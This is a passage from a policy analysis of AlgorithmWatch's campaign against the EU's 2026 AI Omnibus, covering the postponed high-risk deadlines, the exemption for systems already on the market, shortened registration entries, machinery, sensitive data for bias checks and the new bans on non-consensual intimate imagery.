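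| Mandatory public register of AI used by authorities | Refused; a non-public register covers critical infrastructure |
| Independent advisory board | Refused; the coordination centre must involve civil society, and a parliamentary committee plans half-yearly consultations |
| Accessible, user-friendly complaints system | Adopted |
| One contact point throughout a complaint | Partly adopted; the Bundesnetzagentur accepts all complaints but passes many on |
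| Anti-discrimination agency named as a partner of supervisors | Refused; Article 77 bodies receive relevant complaints and information |
| Ban on remote biometric identification in public | Refused; the Act's own restrictions still apply |

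## Opposing delay and the AI Omnibus

Two days before Germany's implementing law took effect, the EU postponed many of the rules that the new German authorities were supposed to enforce. The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gives providers of high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 to comply, depending on the type of system. AlgorithmWatch had argued against a postponement since 2025, mostly in letters and papers it signed with other groups.

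### From "stop the clock" to a new law

Shortly before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a group of companies asked the Commission for a "two-year clock-stop". According to Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, they wanted to pause both these duties and the high-risk rules due a year later, partly to allow time for "further simplification of the new rules". The US government, which threatened tariffs, and member states including Poland and Denmark also pushed for deregulation, according to *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM).

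EDRi's *Open letter* (2025) records that 52 experts, academics and organisations wrote to the Commission on 9 July 2025 to oppose any delay or reopening of the Act. That September, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi, Access Now and ECNL wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They argued that the Commission's lack of response was making national governments hesitate, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. AlgorithmWatch and its Swiss organisation also signed Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, which urged the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the EU's privacy laws.

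On 19 November 2025, the Commission went ahead with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The part on the AI Act became known as the AI Omnibus, and the part on data protection as the Data Omnibus. According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were available, but no more than 16 months late.

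The Council and the Parliament adopted their negotiating positions in March 2026. In April AlgorithmWatch signed Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which called on them and the Commission to abandon the AI Omnibus. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had hoped to finish that month, but a dispute over products under Annex I delayed them. They reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the EU published the law on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk rules would have begun.

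AlgorithmWatch's fullest criticism is in EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper in which nine organisations urged members of the Parliament to vote against the deal. EDRi coordinated the paper and credits AlgorithmWatch with significant contributions. AlgorithmWatch published its own summary, also called *The AI Omnibus*, with the same main objections.

### The arguments for and against delay

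In August 2026, providers of high-risk systems would have had to prove their compliance without finished standards, and in some countries without an authority to ask. A provider could have guessed what an "appropriate" level of accuracy meant, built its product to match, and then had to rebuild it when the standard appeared. A large company can pay for lawyers and survive a wrong guess, but a firm with ten employees might give up the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus, justifies the delay on similar grounds, citing delays in finishing standards and guidance and in setting up authorities, and a risk of much higher costs.

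Some supporters of the proposal thought it did too little. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed "urgently needed relief" but called the draft a first step. A group quoted by Euronews complained that the Commission had not raised the computing power threshold for identifying models with systemic risk, or changed how the Act's copyright rules apply outside the EU. After the law passed, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU had only postponed the problem, so companies would face the same difficulty in 2027.

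AlgorithmWatch and its partners reply that the Commission should have supplied the missing guidance and tools and ensured that authorities had enough resources, instead of changing the law. Employers, public services, hospitals and police forces already use AI, so a delay leaves people without the Act's full protection for longer. The groups also fear that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, giving companies a reason to fight every law again while authorities prepare to enforce it.

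Much of this reply concerns what the Commission should have done in 2024 and 2025. By the spring of 2026, no amount of support could have produced a full set of standards by August, and the joint paper offers little help to a small provider facing that deadline. The groups could have proposed a compromise, for example that authorities issue warnings instead of fines until the standards arrived, or that legislators keep the original date for duties that need no standard, such as telling job applicants that an employer uses AI.

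The case for delay does not address the harm that systems already in use can do during the delay. Late standards also cannot justify changes unrelated to timing. The fear about precedent has some support, since the companies asked for further simplification during the pause. But legislators may reasonably correct a law they find unworkable, even before it applies, and both the Parliament and the Council approved this correction.

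The Omnibus also helps smaller firms more directly by extending simplified technical documentation, previously reserved for small and medium-sized enterprises, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover under 150 million euros. EDRi and its partners accept that small providers need practical support, but object that a company of this size can still build surveillance software. They are right that a system's risk depends more on its use than on the size of its maker.

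### The new dates and the systems that escape them

The Commission had proposed a flexible start, but the final law sets fixed dates. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 16 months later than planned (the joint paper gives 15), and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a year later than planned. Companies now know when they have to comply, but there is no guarantee that the standards will be ready by then. If the standards are late again, companies can repeat the 2025 arguments for delay.

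The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Omnibus keeps the exemption for high-risk systems that are already on the market and do not change significantly. According to the EU text, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements.

For example, a provider that first sells a program for ranking job applicants in November 2027 could still sell it to new employers in 2035 without an assessment of whether it conforms to the Act. EDRi and its partners warn that this encourages providers to launch products before the deadline. Providers update most software regularly, so the number of exempt systems will depend on what authorities regard as a significant change. The 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities remains, and the Act's bans apply to both old and new systems.

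### What the public can learn about a recruitment tool

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Recruitment software normally counts as high-risk under Annex III, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that evaluates applicants' personal characteristics does not qualify for the exemption, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

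Suppose instead that a firm sells a program that reads CVs and copies the details into a standard form. The firm considers this a narrow procedural task and declares the program not high-risk. But if the program fails to recognise foreign degrees and leaves the field blank, qualified applicants could miss out on an interview.

Under the 2024 Act, the firm had to document its assessment and register the program before selling it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49* sets out. Anyone would have been able to read the entry, since European Commission's *Article 71* makes this part of the database public. The Commission proposed to abolish registration for these systems and keep only the firm's internal documentation. Authorities could still have requested the documents, but they would not necessarily have known which firms to ask. Legislators kept the registration but shortened the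 entry:

| What the public could learn | 2024 Act | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name, purpose and whether it is still on the market | Yes | No | Yes |
| Which condition of Article 6(3) the provider relies on | Yes | No | Yes |
| A short summary of the provider's reasons | Yes | No | No |
| EU countries where the product is available | Yes | No | No |
| Starting date | 2 August 2026 | None | 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027, depending on how one reads the law |

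AlgorithmWatch welcomed the decision to keep the registration duty but criticised the shorter entry. Legislators defended the shorter entry as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly, but outsiders need the entry to check this. The provider saves little work, because it still has to write down its full assessment. A rejected applicant could see that the provider claims its system performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. The German register that AlgorithmWatch proposed would not have helped the applicant, because it covered only public bodies.

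The registration duty's starting date is unclear because the Omnibus postponed only part of the chapter on high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as formally applicable from 2 August 2026, but Article 6, which contains the exemption, does not apply until 2 December 2027. The later date is more plausible, since a provider can hardly claim an exemption from a classification that has no legal effect yet. A system already on sale by then might never appear in the database, because the Act requires registration before a system goes on the market.

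### Machinery

If a machine needed an outside safety check, the 2024 Act applied directly to AI that kept the machine safe, such as a camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. The Commission had not proposed to change this, but EDRi and its partners describe intense pressure from industry, the German government and some members of the Parliament to take industrial AI out of the Act's general rules. Broader proposals would have taken out many other regulated products too, and the April letter AlgorithmWatch signed had warned about medical AI in particular. The final law takes out only machinery.

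AI in machinery now falls into the same category as AI in vehicles and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

AlgorithmWatch objects that machinery law may address physical safety but was not designed for risks to fundamental rights. Its example is AI in machines that affects how fast people work or how closely employers monitor them. This criticism gives too little weight to the Commission's duty to carry over the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data and human oversight. Software intended to monitor and evaluate workers can also remain high-risk under Annex III.

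The change still leaves gaps. The Commission has to write the new rules as "health and safety requirements", a format poorly suited to addressing discrimination. The list of provisions it must carry over also omits deployers' duties, so the AI Act may no longer require an employer to tell staff about such a system.

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component for all products. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The groups expect providers to present risky systems as efficiency tools, although the exception for dangerous failures should cover the most serious cases.

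### Sensitive data and weaker duties

Checking whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing which applicants belong to it. EU law strictly limits the use of data on ethnicity, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed to widen the exception, and the final law extends it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models.

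The law allows the processing only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, is insufficient for the purpose. The company must restrict access, may not pass the data on, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias.

AlgorithmWatch agrees that detecting bias matters but fears that companies will come to treat sensitive data as a normal part of AI development. The joint paper adds that replacing names with codes, one of the required safeguards, offers limited protection because advanced AI tools can often identify the people anyway. AlgorithmWatch is in a difficult position because it also campaigns against algorithmic discrimination, which is hard to prove without this kind of data. Its concern is most convincing for systems outside the high-risk category. Companies that build them only have to record their reasons for using the data in their own files, so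 misuse may go unnoticed even though data protection authorities can still investigate.

Another change affects bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. When they want documents under the AI Act, they must now request them from the market surveillance authority, which obtains them from the company if necessary. The authority must answer without undue delay, but EDRi and its partners expect the extra step to slow investigations. In Germany, many of these requests will go to the Bundesnetzagentur, which plans to have only a small staff for this work. The bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

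Companies also no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only to take measures that support this. The groups call this a weakening, and they are right, because an authority can hardly prove a breach when the law requires no particular level of knowledge. They were more satisfied with the rules on fundamental rights impact assessments, which remain. Deployers may now reuse parts of their data protection assessments for these, which the groups accept where the two overlap.

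### The new bans

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Legislators added these bans during the negotiations; neither the 2024 Act nor the Commission's proposal contained them.

A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for this purpose. It also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Deployers break it only if they use a system in order to create such material.

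EDRi and its partners call the harms "real and severe" and describe intimate images made without consent as gender-based abuse, but they object to how legislators introduced the bans. Article 112 of the Act already provides for a yearly review of the list of banned practices, which would have left time to consult the people affected. The groups also worry that broad wording could lead companies to block lawful material, such as sexual health information or the work of consenting adults. They suspect that a popular ban made a package of weaker safeguards look protective, while emotion recognition in policing and migration remained legal.

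The final text addresses some of these concerns. It exempts images made with consent and non-realistic art, and a provider is not liable merely because someone has substantially altered its system. Companies may still block too much, because they have to judge which safeguards are reasonable. The groups preferred a ban proposed after an Article 112 review, but that would have needed its own law, and victims would probably have waited longer. This preference is in tension with their argument that delay leaves people unprotected.

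### The complaint about how the law came about

AlgorithmWatch criticises the whole process for weak evidence, a rushed timetable, too little consultation in the public interest and the lack of a proper impact assessment, the Commission's usual study of a proposal's likely effects. The joint paper accuses the Commission of relying on "reality check" discussions with industry and neglecting the Act's advisory forum. In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch and others were still asking the AI Office to set up this forum in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

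The European Commission defends the proposal by saying that consultations throughout 2025 revealed practical problems that the law had to address. Legislators received a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor on 20 January 2026, before the Parliament and the Council adopted their positions.

Consultations can show that companies are struggling to comply, but they are a poor way to measure how a delay harms people who may not know that AI affects them. To estimate that harm, the Commission would have had to examine how many high-risk systems providers were likely to launch in the additional 16 months, and how many of those would remain exempt afterwards.
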